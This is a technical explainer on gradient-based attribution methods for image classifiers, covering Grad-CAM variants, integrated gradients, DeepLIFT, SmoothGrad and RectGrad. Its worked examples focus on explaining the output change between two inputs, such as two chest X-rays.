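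A single logit has the opposite weakness. If a darker exposure raised the logits for pneumonia and tuberculosis by 2 each, a map for the pneumonia logit would show positive shares adding up to 2, even though the balance between the two diagnoses hadn't changed. Taking the gradient of the difference between the two logits cancels any change they share.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, do this for single images. Grad-CAM's maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala", two similar blue birds, are nearly identical on a photo of a blue grosbeak, because the blue body raises both logits. Finer-CAM takes the gradient of

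y_c − γy_d,

where c is the correct class, d is a similar one, and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The highlight then moves from the body to the wings, where the species differ.

Finer-CAM was evaluated by hiding the 5% of pixels that each method highlighted most and measuring how much further confidence fell in the correct class than in the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this gap rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The gain is modest, and the measure favors Finer-CAM, which computes the same contrast. The score on a more standard deletion test, which tracks only confidence in the correct class, barely changed (0.079 to 0.076, where lower is better).

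To use a logit difference for a pair of inputs, only the gradient has to change. It is taken from y_c − y_d, and the activation differences stay the same. Finer-CAM multiplies y_d by a factor γ, which is 0.6 by default, but γ = 1 is easier to interpret here. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so with γ = 1 the shares add up to the change in that logarithm, while with γ = 0.6 their sum has no such meaning.

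### Adding up the channels

Each channel now has a signed share at every position, so a layer with 512 channels yields 512 maps. Almost every method sums these across channels into a single map. This preserves completeness because the sum over positions still equals the estimated output change.

But shares with opposite signs cancel at the same position. If one channel contributes +3 because a new shadow appeared and another contributes −3 because an old patch vanished from the same spot, the map shows zero there, as if nothing had changed. D-GC takes the absolute value only after summing the channels, so it can't recover the two changes. Listing the channels with the largest shares next to the map would reveal most of the serious cases.

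### Removing the minus signs

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because they want only the features that support a class. They argue that negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture, and they found that keeping those values made the maps worse at locating the right object. When comparing two inputs, however, the negative shares help explain why the outputs differ.

Here is what each treatment does to the old patch and the clear lung tissue from the pneumonia example, whose gradients were +0.1 and −2:

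| Treatment | Old patch | Clear tissue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | −0.3 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| ReLU on the shares | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Absolute value of the shares | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| ReLU on the gradients, before multiplying | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

Applying ReLU to the shares seems harmless here only because the score rose. If the doctor swaps the scans to explain a fall of 1.7, the shares become +0.3 for the old patch and −2.0 for the lung tissue. ReLU then zeroes the lung tissue's share, which caused the fall, and highlights the old patch, which partly offset it.

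The last row of the table corresponds to LayerCAM, one of several Grad-CAM variants that Cai compares. LayerCAM removes negative gradients, multiplies the rest by the activations and applies ReLU again at the end. This is a sensible way to keep positive evidence for a single image, because activations are usually zero or above and the product then has the same sign as the gradient. It fails for activation differences, which are often negative. In the example, LayerCAM would discard the lung tissue because its gradient is negative and the old patch because its share is negative, producing an empty map for a rise of 1.7. Another variant, GradCAM-E, applies ReLU to each channel's product before adding them up, which prevents channels from cancelling but overstates the total. Cai argues that both variants rest on a confusion between locating objects well and explaining the network well.

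Any subtraction of one map from another, whether to compare classes or inputs, has to come before ReLU. Suppose a position scores −1 for "blue grosbeak" and −3 for "grandala". The difference is +2, so the position favours the grosbeak. Applying ReLU first would turn both scores into zero, so their difference would be zero too.

Two separate maps can preserve both signs. Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of the gradient to highlight regions that lower a class's score, such as the cat in a map for "dog". For a pair of inputs, one map can likewise show the differences that raised the output and the other those that lowered it. Together, the two maps contain every share in the signed map.

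D-GC takes the absolute value instead. Ancona and colleagues criticise the same step in early pixel-level saliency maps because it hides whether evidence is positive or negative. The step is easier to defend in D-GC because Eckstein and colleagues mostly need to know where the important differences are. They threshold the map to find a small region, copy that region from the real image into the counterfactual, and check whether the classifier returns to its original prediction.

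Even so, the sign would help, because the absolute value can put a position into the mask even if the edit there lowered the probability of class j. Restoring the original at that position should raise the probability, which is the opposite of the intended effect. This may be rare in practice, because the generator is meant to produce images of class j, and most of its large edits presumably make that class more probable.

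### Scaling the map for display

Draelos and Carin describe the standard last step as applying ReLU and rescaling the map to values from 0 to 1. This makes a single map easy to read, but differences in size between maps are lost. A pair whose largest share is 4 and a pair whose largest share is 0.04 both get a cell of maximum brightness. The map for a patient whose score hardly moved between March and September may therefore be as vivid as the map for a patient who became seriously ill.

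Rescaling causes a further problem if the map still has signs. Stretching shares from −0.5 to +4 onto the range from 0 to 1 moves zero to 0.11. The position that lowered the output then looks as if it had no effect, and positions with no effect look slightly positive. A colour scale centred on zero, with the same limits for every pair, avoids both problems. Very small shares are hard to see on this scale, but those positions have little effect on the output.

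Enlarging the map also means that its values no longer add up to the output change. When a 14 by 14 grid becomes a 224 by 224 picture, each cell covers 256 pixels, so the pixel values add up to roughly 256 times the original total. A completeness check therefore has to sum the cells of the original grid.

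## What can be done when a single gradient misleads?

The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many points between the two inputs. For example, a network might output min(1, u + v), where u and v are two activations. The output rises with u + v until it reaches 1, then stays there. If u and v are both 0 for the first input and both 1 for the second, the true output change is 1.

| Gradient taken at | Gradient for u and v | Shares of u and v | Total |
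|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Second input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Average over the steps between | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

The first-order rule gives either twice the true change or zero, depending on which endpoint's gradient it uses. If u and v rise together, their sum reaches 1 halfway, so each gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and averages 0.5.

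The flat part of this function is an example of saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a similar small network to show that saturation also makes it misleading to test one activation at a time. For the second input, the output stays at 1 if either u or v alone is set back to 0. These tests suggest that neither activation mattered, although together they caused the entire rise. An X-ray with two new shadows could behave like this if either shadow were enough for a high score.

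Saturation seems to be common in image networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took 30 random ImageNet photos and gradually brightened each one from black to normal while running it through Inception, a 22-layer classifier. The probability of the top class flattened out for every photo, for most of them at about a fifth of normal brightness. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too, so switching from the probability to a logit or an intermediate layer doesn't fully solve the problem.

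For a photo of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of or above the camera. Blacking out those areas changed the probability of "reflex camera" only from 0.994 to 0.997. Two similar scans probably have less saturation between them than a photo and a black image do. But if the scans give different outputs, the gradient must be nonzero somewhere between them, even if it is close to zero at both.

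### Averaging along a straight line

To apply the integrated gradients of Sundararajan and colleagues to a pair at a hidden layer, the activations z₁ and z₂ replace the baseline and the input. The straight line between them is

z(α) = z₁ + α(z₂ − z₁),

where α runs from 0 to 1. The share of unit i is

shareᵢ = Δzᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zᵢ at z(α)) dα.

The integral is the average gradient along the line, so this is the first-order rule with an average in place of a single gradient.

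Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let φ(α) = g(z(α)) be the output at fraction α of the way. Each activation changes at the constant rate Δzᵢ, so

φ′(α) = Σ (∂g/∂zᵢ at z(α)) × Δzᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the output change, φ(1) − φ(0) = g(z₂) − g(z₁), on the left and the sum of the shares on the right. Networks have kinks where units switch on or off, but crossing a finite number of them doesn't affect the integral.

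The proof covers only g, the part of the network above the layer, but it still accounts for the whole network's output change because z₁ and z₂ are the activations that the two inputs produce. Swapping the inputs reverses the path, so every share changes sign but keeps its size. This avoids the problem with D-GC, where the result depended on which image supplied the gradient.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

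1. Run the network on both inputs and store z₁ and z₂.
2. Divide the line between them into m equal steps.
3. At each step, feed the intermediate activations into g and run a backward pass from the output to the layer.
4. Average the m gradients for each unit and multiply by its activation difference.
5. Add up the shares. If the total doesn't match the output change, use more steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Those figures are for attribution to the network's inputs. Attribution to a hidden layer presumably takes fewer steps, because less of the network lies above it. For min(1, u + v), taking the gradient at the end of each step gives a total of 0.8 with 5 steps and 0.98 with 51.

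Computing the shares takes m forward and backward passes through g, however many units the layer has. For the VGG16 layer with 401,408 activations, 50 steps give all the shares. The steps don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

### Blending the pixels instead

The straight line may pass through combinations of activations that no image produces. An alternative is to blend the two images, x(α) = x₁ + α(x₂ − x₁), and run each blend through the network. The activations h(x(α)) still start at z₁ and end at z₂, but they usually trace a curve, because some units respond early in the blend and others late. The share of unit i is then

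shareᵢ ≈ Σₖ (∂g/∂zᵢ at step k) × (zᵢ at step k − zᵢ at step k−1).

This is a Riemann-Stieltjes sum, which multiplies each gradient by the activation's change during that step instead of by a constant. In the limit of small steps, completeness holds for the same reason as before.

The two paths can give very different shares. Suppose u responds to faint shadows and v only to dark ones. As the second image fades in, u rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the blend and v during the second half. The output min(1, u + v) reaches 1 before v starts to rise, so u gets a share of 1 and v gets 0. The straight line gives them 0.5 each. Both pairs of shares add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

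The curve's advantage is that every set of activations along it comes from an image. But a blend of two X-rays is an odd image, showing two half-transparent rib cages if the scans don't line up perfectly. Every step also has to run through the whole network instead of just g. And the order in which u and v rose comes from the fade, so the patient's lungs may not have changed in that order.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric variables equally. Two variables u and v get the same share if swapping them never changes g's output and they have the same starting value and the same ending value. The straight line seems the better default for a pair, mainly because it takes less computation and doesn't depend on the order of an artificial fade, though the theorem doesn't make it correct. Computing the shares along both paths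 is a useful check, since a share that changes a lot between them depends heavily on the method.

Following a straight path between two inputs can also give misleading results. In an example from *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path from a black image to a photo, but the gradients for individual pixels stayed large. Large positive and negative shares can build up over such a stretch and cancel in the total, so a completeness check won't detect them. The paper proposes using a path that adapts to the network instead.

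### Conductance

The sum along the curve also approximates a quantity called conductance. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, started from integrated gradients for pixels and calculated how much of the pixels' attribution flows through a given hidden unit y:

conductance of y = Σᵢ (change in pixel i) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα.

In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) moved the sum over pixels inside the integral. The sum over all pixels of each pixel's change times ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which y changes during the blend. The expression therefore becomes the integral of ∂f/∂y over the changes in y, which is the same as the curve's formula.

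This made conductance much easier to compute, because the later version needs only ordinary gradients. The original needed custom gradient code and scaled badly, so Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 ImageNet photos. In that experiment, switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484 in the network, was enough to change the prediction. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the later version to a language model that ranks search results.

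### RSI-Grad-CAM and its two warnings

*RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) fixes Grad-CAM by replacing the gradients in its formula with Riemann-Stieltjes sums. The method computes a sum for every unit as the input is blended from a black image to a photo.

Lucas and colleagues tested the method on 12,525 ImageNet photos with VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16. The maps looked much like Grad-CAM's when the classifier was unsure, but differed more as the probability approached 100%. For a photo of guitar picks that the network classified with 100% probability, Grad-CAM's map was too faint to see, while the new map highlighted the picks. The method explains the probability rather than the logit. Lucas and colleagues note that using the logit would reduce saturation at the output, so this simpler change would have given some of the improvement, but they add that saturation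 can affect any layer.

For a pair of inputs, it makes sense to use the sums directly. They already include the activation differences and add up to the output change. Multiplying them by the activations, as Grad-CAM's formula does, destroys this completeness. Lucas and colleagues' implementation also drops units whose activation, activation change or sum isn't positive. This would discard the clear lung tissue in the pneumonia example, as LayerCAM would.

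Lucas and colleagues warn that it is hard to choose a baseline when applying integrated gradients to a hidden layer. A black image can reasonably represent the absence of features in the input, but it is unclear which hidden activations mean that a feature is absent. Comparing two real inputs avoids this problem because the first input supplies the baseline, but the points between the two inputs are still artificial.

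The other warning concerns implementation invariance, the property that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. Integrated gradients has this property for pixels. Lucas and colleagues warn that for a hidden layer, it may hold for the part of the network above the layer but not for the whole network. Using a real pair of inputs doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose one network computes its output as u × v. Another has the hidden activations p = u + v and q = u − v and computes (p² − q²)/4, which equals u × v. If u and v both rise from 0 to 1, integrating the gradient along the straight line between those points attributes 0.5 of the output change to each. In the second network, p rises from 0 to 2 and is assigned the full change of 1, while q stays at 0 and is assigned none. The first network therefore seems to rely on two features equally and the second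 on only one, even though both always give the same output.

Summing over channels removes this disagreement. If u and v are channels at the same position, the share there is 1 in both networks' maps. More generally, any invertible linear remixing of the channels at each position leaves the straight-line map unchanged. The map is therefore safer to interpret than a ranking of channels, though it can still differ if the networks store the same information at different positions.

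In their 2018 paper on conductance, Shrikumar and colleagues say that attribution to hidden units inherits implementation invariance. The two papers are compatible if this means that the result doesn't depend on how the network computes g, as long as the units stay the same.

### Averaging only the two endpoint gradients

Many steps are unnecessary if g is quadratic in the activations, meaning that it contains no products of more than two of them. Its gradient then changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the average gradient along the line is the mean of the two endpoint gradients. Using this mean gives exactly the same shares as integrated gradients, which is why it gave the right total of 5 for the product network in the previous section. A single gradient at the midpoint also gives the same shares.

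The guarantee does not hold for functions with kinks or higher powers. For min(1, u + v), the endpoint average gives the right answer as both activations go from 0 to 1, but only because the kink is halfway along the path. If u and v rise to 2 instead, the output still rises by 1. The endpoint average is still 0.5 for each activation, so the shares are 1 each and add up to 2. Averaging the gradients along the full path gives 0.25 for each activation, because the path crosses the kink a quarter of the way along, and this yields the correct shares of 0.5.

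The worst case is a function that is flat at both ends. Suppose the output stays at 0 until u + v reaches 0.5, rises steadily to 1 when u + v is 1.5, and then stays there. As u and v go from 0 to 1, both endpoint gradients are zero, and the estimate misses the entire change. The midpoint gradient is 1 for each activation and doubles it. Comparing the total with the output change catches all of these errors, so it is reasonable to try the cheap version first and add steps if the check fails. (Second-order corrections are another option, which a later section tests.)

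### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT, from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the steps. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and stores both sets of activations. When two inputs are compared, the first is the reference. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses DeepLIFT alongside integrated gradients to trace concepts in a vision model back to pixels.

The method then works backwards through the network as an ordinary gradient calculation would, except at the nonlinear steps. If such a step turns a number s into y, the Rescale rule replaces its local slope with

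(y₂ − y₁) / (s₂ − s₁),

the output difference divided by the input difference. If s barely changed, the rule uses the ordinary slope, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

In the example, let s = u + v and y = min(1, s). When u and v both go from 0 to 1, s goes from 0 to 2 and y goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio of the change in y to the change in s is 1/2. The sum is linear, with a slope of 1 for each input. Each input's share is its change times this slope times the ratio, or 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. Path averaging gives the same shares, but this method needs only one backward pass.

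For a single nonlinear step, the ratio equals the average slope between s₁ and s₂. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) therefore describes the Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Across several layers the two methods can differ, because the Rescale rule multiplies the layers' average slopes, while integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point along the path and then averages the products.

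Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks,

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which have the same output for every input. Between (0, 0) and (3, 1), that output rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale rule, first network | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rescale rule, second network | 2 | −1 |

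So DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance even for the network's inputs. The attributions could change if an engineer rewrote the network in an equivalent form.

The Rescale rule also fails for multiplication. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT loses completeness in networks that multiply activations together, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. For example, if the output is u × v and both activations go from 0 to 1, the output changes by 1. An ordinary gradient at the second input gives each activation a share of 1, for a total of 2. Attention heads also multiply activations, so the plain rule is unreliable for most language models and many newer image networks.

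The Rescale rule's main advantage is speed. In a test by Shrikumar and colleagues on a small network for handwritten digits, it took 14 seconds, while the path method with 10 steps took 564 seconds, though the path code was poorly batched. Both methods had almost the same error as a single gradient times the activation difference. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this similarity, because the single gradient remains vulnerable to saturation.

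### What equal shares hide

The same shares can describe very different networks. In each row below, u and v go from 0 to 1, and the output rises by 1.

| Output | Change if only u rises | Change if only v rises | Straight-line shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, u + v) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (u + v)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| u × v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Either activation alone is enough for the full rise in the first network, while both are necessary in the last. An attribution map looks the same for all three networks, so a doctor who wants to know which kind she is dealing with can't tell from the map.

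The equal split is least natural for u × v. If u and v rise one at a time, the whole change in the output comes when the second one rises. Along the straight line, they rise together and share the credit equally. This is a convention for treating u and v alike, and nothing in the network makes each of them responsible for half.

Only part of the output change is open to convention. For any change in a product,

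u₂v₂ − u₁v₁ = v₁Δu + u₁Δv + ΔuΔv.

The first term is the effect of changing only u from the first input, and the second is the effect of changing only v. The last term is an interaction, which appears only when both change. For a pair that goes from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the three terms are 1, 2 and 2. The straight line splits the interaction equally, giving u a share of 2 and v a share of 3. When both activations start at 0, the whole change is interaction.

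Researchers disagree about how to divide a change in min(u, v) between u and v. Suppose u rises from 0 to 1 and v from 0 to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between the two inputs, u is always smaller, so it gets a share of 1 and v gets 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which u and v could change, and gives them 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective".

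Shrikumar and colleagues, in the DeepLIFT paper, consider the first answer misleading. They designed a second rule, RevealCancel, that separates the positive and negative contributions to each nonlinear step and averages over the order in which they are added. It gives u and v half each. Their objection is reasonable, because the output would have stayed at 0 if v had never risen. But neither pair of numbers shows that v rose much further than it needed to, since a rise from 0 to 1 would have had the same effect.

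Ancona and colleagues prove that the shares from the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the network behaves linearly. One number per feature can't represent interactions between features, so using more steps or a better path won't solve this problem.

For a few important activations, one can measure the interaction directly. Starting from the first input, one changes u alone, v alone and then both, and subtracts the two separate effects from the joint effect. The result is −1 for min(1, u + v), 0 for (u + v)/2 and +1 for u × v, so it distinguishes all three networks. Testing one pair takes three extra runs, but a layer with 401,408 activations has about 80 billion pairs, so this is practical only for activations or regions that the attribution map has already identified as important. The map can miss important ones if their shares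 cancel.

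## Why are pixel maps noisy, and what does a hidden layer change?

The first-order rule and path averaging work on pixels as well as on hidden activations. Pixel maps have the finest possible resolution, but they usually look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) studies saliency maps, which show the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel. It calls them noisy because the pixels they highlight look randomly chosen to a human eye.

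The same network and photo give the same map every time, so this noise isn't random in the statistical sense. The speckles could accurately show how the network responds to each pixel, or they could be accurate only for tiny changes and useless for explaining larger ones.

### Gradients that change too quickly

Smilkov and colleagues added so little noise to a photo that the two versions looked identical, then moved from one to the other in small steps. The classifier gave the right answer throughout, but the gradient for the pixel they followed swung sharply, even as a fraction of the largest gradient in the image. A function with one input can do the same:

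f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The output stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. Someone who looked only at the slope could conclude that raising x lowers the output.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a saliency map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) × Σ (gradient at x + noise).

About 50 noisy copies were enough, with noise at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. In the toy function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 already brings the average slope to almost exactly 1.

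They inspected 200 random images and found the averaged maps more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients. But they judged this by eye, and averaging tends to smooth a map whatever caused the speckle. They acknowledge that the improvement may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### Which frequencies a map shows

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains the speckle by splitting the network's function into waves of different frequencies. Frequency here means how fast the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the picture is.

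The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so taking a gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency ω. That is how a ripple of height 0.01 became a slope of 10. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which removes high frequencies. The combined factor is

ω × exp(−σ²ω²/2).

It is largest at ω = 1/σ and small on either side, so the noise level decides which frequencies dominate the map. Suppose pixel A contributes a steady slope of 1, and pixel B contributes only the ripple, with a slope of 10 at its current value:

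| Noise level σ | Average slope for A | Average slope for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | almost 0 |

The ranking reverses as σ rises, and each row is correct for its own range of pixel values. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the same kind of contradiction can occur when SmoothGrad averages squared gradients. They still recommend squaring, which improved SmoothGrad's score on an ImageNet deletion test from 0.179 to 0.157 (lower is better). Squaring doesn't help much with a pair of inputs, because it removes the sign. Squared slopes also can't cancel, so the filtering argument seems to fit the plain average better.

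Path averaging between two inputs doesn't require choosing a noise level, because the inputs set the range to average over. If x goes from 0 to 1, the average slope of the toy function is 1.008, and the ripple hardly matters. If x goes only from 0 to 0.001, the average slope is 9.4, because the ripple causes most of that small change. Smoothing the ripple away would give the wrong explanation in the second case.

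### Is a noisy map wrong?

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, 2025) tested whether the speckle comes from the network. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply ReLU bends at zero. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), with ten random seeds each, sharper bends gave raw gradient maps with more fine detail on average, so at least part of the speckle reflects the function the network learned. They also argue that SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by explaining a simplified substitute for the network, which makes the explanation less faithful.

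Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, take the opposite view. They covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of random pixel values and trained a network on these images. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps still highlighted it. They conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful.

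That conclusion depends on what the map is supposed to show. A nonzero gradient means that a slight change to the patch would change the score, which is true even though the patch is useless for the task. A follow-up measurement used the same patch in every image, so nothing in training particularly pushed the network to become insensitive to changes there. The map showed the network's sensitivity accurately but was misleading about which pixels had helped it recognise the object.

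Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) ran a test with a clearer right answer in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photos in a grid, two of them showing the same class, and cut the network's connections so that only one photo could affect a given class score. The earlier version of the study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), reports that the noisy, gradient-based pixel maps correctly put nearly all their attribution on that photo. The smooth maps that Grad-CAM and most of its relatives produced at the last layer also highlighted the second photo of the same class, which couldn't have affected the score.

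A noisy saliency map usually seems to show a noisy gradient accurately. The mistake is to treat that gradient as an explanation of a large change.

### Irrelevant features and the backward pass

Kim and colleagues suggest that pixel maps are also noisy because networks pass on irrelevant features instead of filtering them out, so the gradient also reaches irrelevant pixels. For 100 photos, they switched off hidden activations over either the object or the background, in random order, and measured how far the correct class's logit stayed ahead of the runner-up's. Switching off the object's activations reduced this lead much more. Yet the feature maps seemed to keep background features about as often as object features, though the researchers judged this by looking at the maps and didn't count activations.

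They also followed the gradient backwards through Inception v4. Background areas were faint near the output and became prominent closer to the pixels. They attribute this to each layer multiplying the gradient again, which makes small errors grow exponentially. That explanation is incomplete, because the object's gradients pass through the same multiplications. The background's gradients would have to grow faster than the object's, which they didn't measure. Still, the fainter background near the output is a reason to stop the backward pass at a hidden layer.

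Their remedy, RectGrad, changes the backward pass. At each ReLU it multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient arriving there, and lets the gradient through only if the product is above a threshold. The threshold is usually high enough to block 98% of units. Suppose the output is

a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄

and the activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad picks a₂, although a₃ has the largest effect. This makes sense for finding evidence in favour of a class. For a pair it would discard the differences that lowered the output, and it uses whole activations where a pair needs activation differences.

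To test RectGrad, they replaced the pixels that each method ranked lowest with a constant, retrained a network on the altered images and measured the loss of accuracy. A lower score means that the method had correctly identified unimportant pixels:

| Ranking method | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.338 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 |
| Random order | 0.444 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.444 |
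| Raw gradient | 0.446 |

SmoothGrad and the raw gradient ranked pixels no better than chance. Smoothing may make a map easier to look at without improving its ranking, at least on CIFAR-10's small images.

RectGrad scores well but has a serious problem. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined methods with modified backward passes and found that nearly all of them, including RectGrad, produce maps that don't depend on the parameters in later layers. DeepLIFT was the exception. Later layers turn features into a decision, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

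Kim and colleagues argued that RectGrad does depend on the class, because its maps changed when an adversarial attack changed the answer. But an attack also changes the activations that RectGrad uses, so the changed maps don't prove this. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a shared rule that filters out negative values and makes the map more like the input image. If so, clear outlines in a map are partly outlines of the input image.

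### What a pair adds, and what a layer can remove

Comparing two inputs can remove speckle or create more of it. If someone paints out a pacemaker, the pixels outside the edit get no share of the change in output, however noisy their gradients are. But the March and September X-rays differ at nearly every pixel, because the exposure, the sensor's grain and the patient's position are never quite the same.

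Each of these small differences is multiplied by a noisy gradient. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 shares, one per pixel. If each had a size of 0.001 and a random sign, their sizes would add up to about 50, but the positive and negative shares would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.2. The map would be covered in speckle that explains little of the doctor's 1.7.

A hidden layer can help because many of these shares cancel inside the network. Suppose a filter subtracts pixel a from its neighbour b, and the output rises by 20 for each increase of 1 in the filter's activation. If a brighter exposure adds 0.1 to both pixels, the pixel map shows shares of −2 for a and +2 for b. The filter's activation doesn't change, so its share in the hidden layer's map is 0.

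How much a layer removes depends on the filter and on the change:

| Change | Pixel values | Filter | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure adds 0.1 | 0.3, 0.8 become 0.4, 0.9 | Difference | Stays at 0.5 |
| Exposure multiplies by 1.1 | 0.3, 0.8 become 0.33, 0.88 | Difference | 0.5 becomes 0.55 |
| Fine stripes shift by a pixel | 0, 1 become 1, 0 | Average | Stays at 0.5 |
| A spot moves within the window | 0, 1 become 1, 0 | Maximum | Stays at 1 |
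| A spot moves out of the window | 0, 1 become 0, 0 | Maximum | 1 becomes 0 |

A filter that averages nine pixels also cuts the standard deviation of independent grain to a third. Lighting that varies across the image is harder to remove, and so are shifts large enough to move a feature into another cell. Those shifts leave the pairs of positive and negative shares described earlier.

A trained network won't necessarily suppress these differences. In the one-pixel attacks that Vargas and Su studied, the difference grew with depth. If the rest of the network responds to a shift or a lighting difference, that difference belongs in the explanation.

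### A benefit of pairing at any depth

One kind of misleading attribution disappears through pairing alone. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer to compensate. If a unit in that layer originally computes w·x + b, the new bias is b − w·m, and

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

All later activations, the output and the gradient therefore stay the same, but gradient times input changes from gradient × x to gradient × (x + m).

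With a pair, the constant cancels:

gradient × [(x₂ + m) − (x₁ + m)] = gradient × (x₂ − x₁).

For example, a hospital might store pixels on a scale from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Suppose the output is 3 times one pixel, plus a bias, and that pixel rises by 0.5 between the scans:

| | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel in March and September | 0.2 and 0.7 | −0.8 and −0.3 |
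| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Output in September | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient × September pixel | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Gradient × pixel difference | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Kindermans and colleagues tested the shift on handwritten digits with a fully connected network. Raw gradients were identical for both scales, but gradient times input differed. Integrated gradients changed with an all-zeros baseline but stayed the same with a black image as the baseline, because the black image's pixel values shifted with the scale. When they added a checkerboard instead of a uniform constant, integrated gradients changed with the black baseline too, and the checkerboard appeared in the map.

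A real pair handles the checkerboard as well, since both inputs contain it. Path averaging keeps this property because every point on the line moves by the same m. (In convolutional networks that pad the borders with zeros, the padding has to shift too.)

Moving to a hidden layer also avoids this problem, because the first layer has already absorbed the constant. But the same problem can occur one layer up, where the next layer's bias can offset a constant added to a channel. That would change gradient times activation but not gradient times activation difference. Neither using a hidden layer nor taking the difference corrects for a September scan that is simply brighter, because only one input receives the constant, so it doesn't cancel.

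### What a cell describes

Deeper feature maps have lower resolution. For a 224 by 224 image, each cell in a 28 by 28 map corresponds to an 8 by 8 pixel patch, while each cell in the 7 by 7 map at the end of many ResNets corresponds to a 32 by 32 patch. A new nodule 10 pixels wide would occupy a small part of one such patch. Enlarging the map smoothly hides the grid but adds no information about where the nodule is.

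Enlargement also assumes that each cell describes the pixels directly beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this on 7 by 7 feature maps. They picked one cell and changed the image in up to 500 small steps to push all of that cell's activations towards zero. They then checked which pixels had changed most.

When ResNet101 processed a photo of a bear, some cells in the feature map depended mainly on a small part of the bear, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a shallower face recognition network, cells matched the areas beneath them fairly well, but in deeper ones, cells at the top of the map depended on the centre of the face. Similarly, a bright cell at the edge of an X-ray's feature map could reflect something in the middle of the lung.

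Zhang and Günther judged these maps by eye. Their procedure also finds only one way of removing an activation, which may not involve every pixel that contributed to it. Still, a few clear mismatches are enough to show that the assumption isn't generally safe in deep networks.

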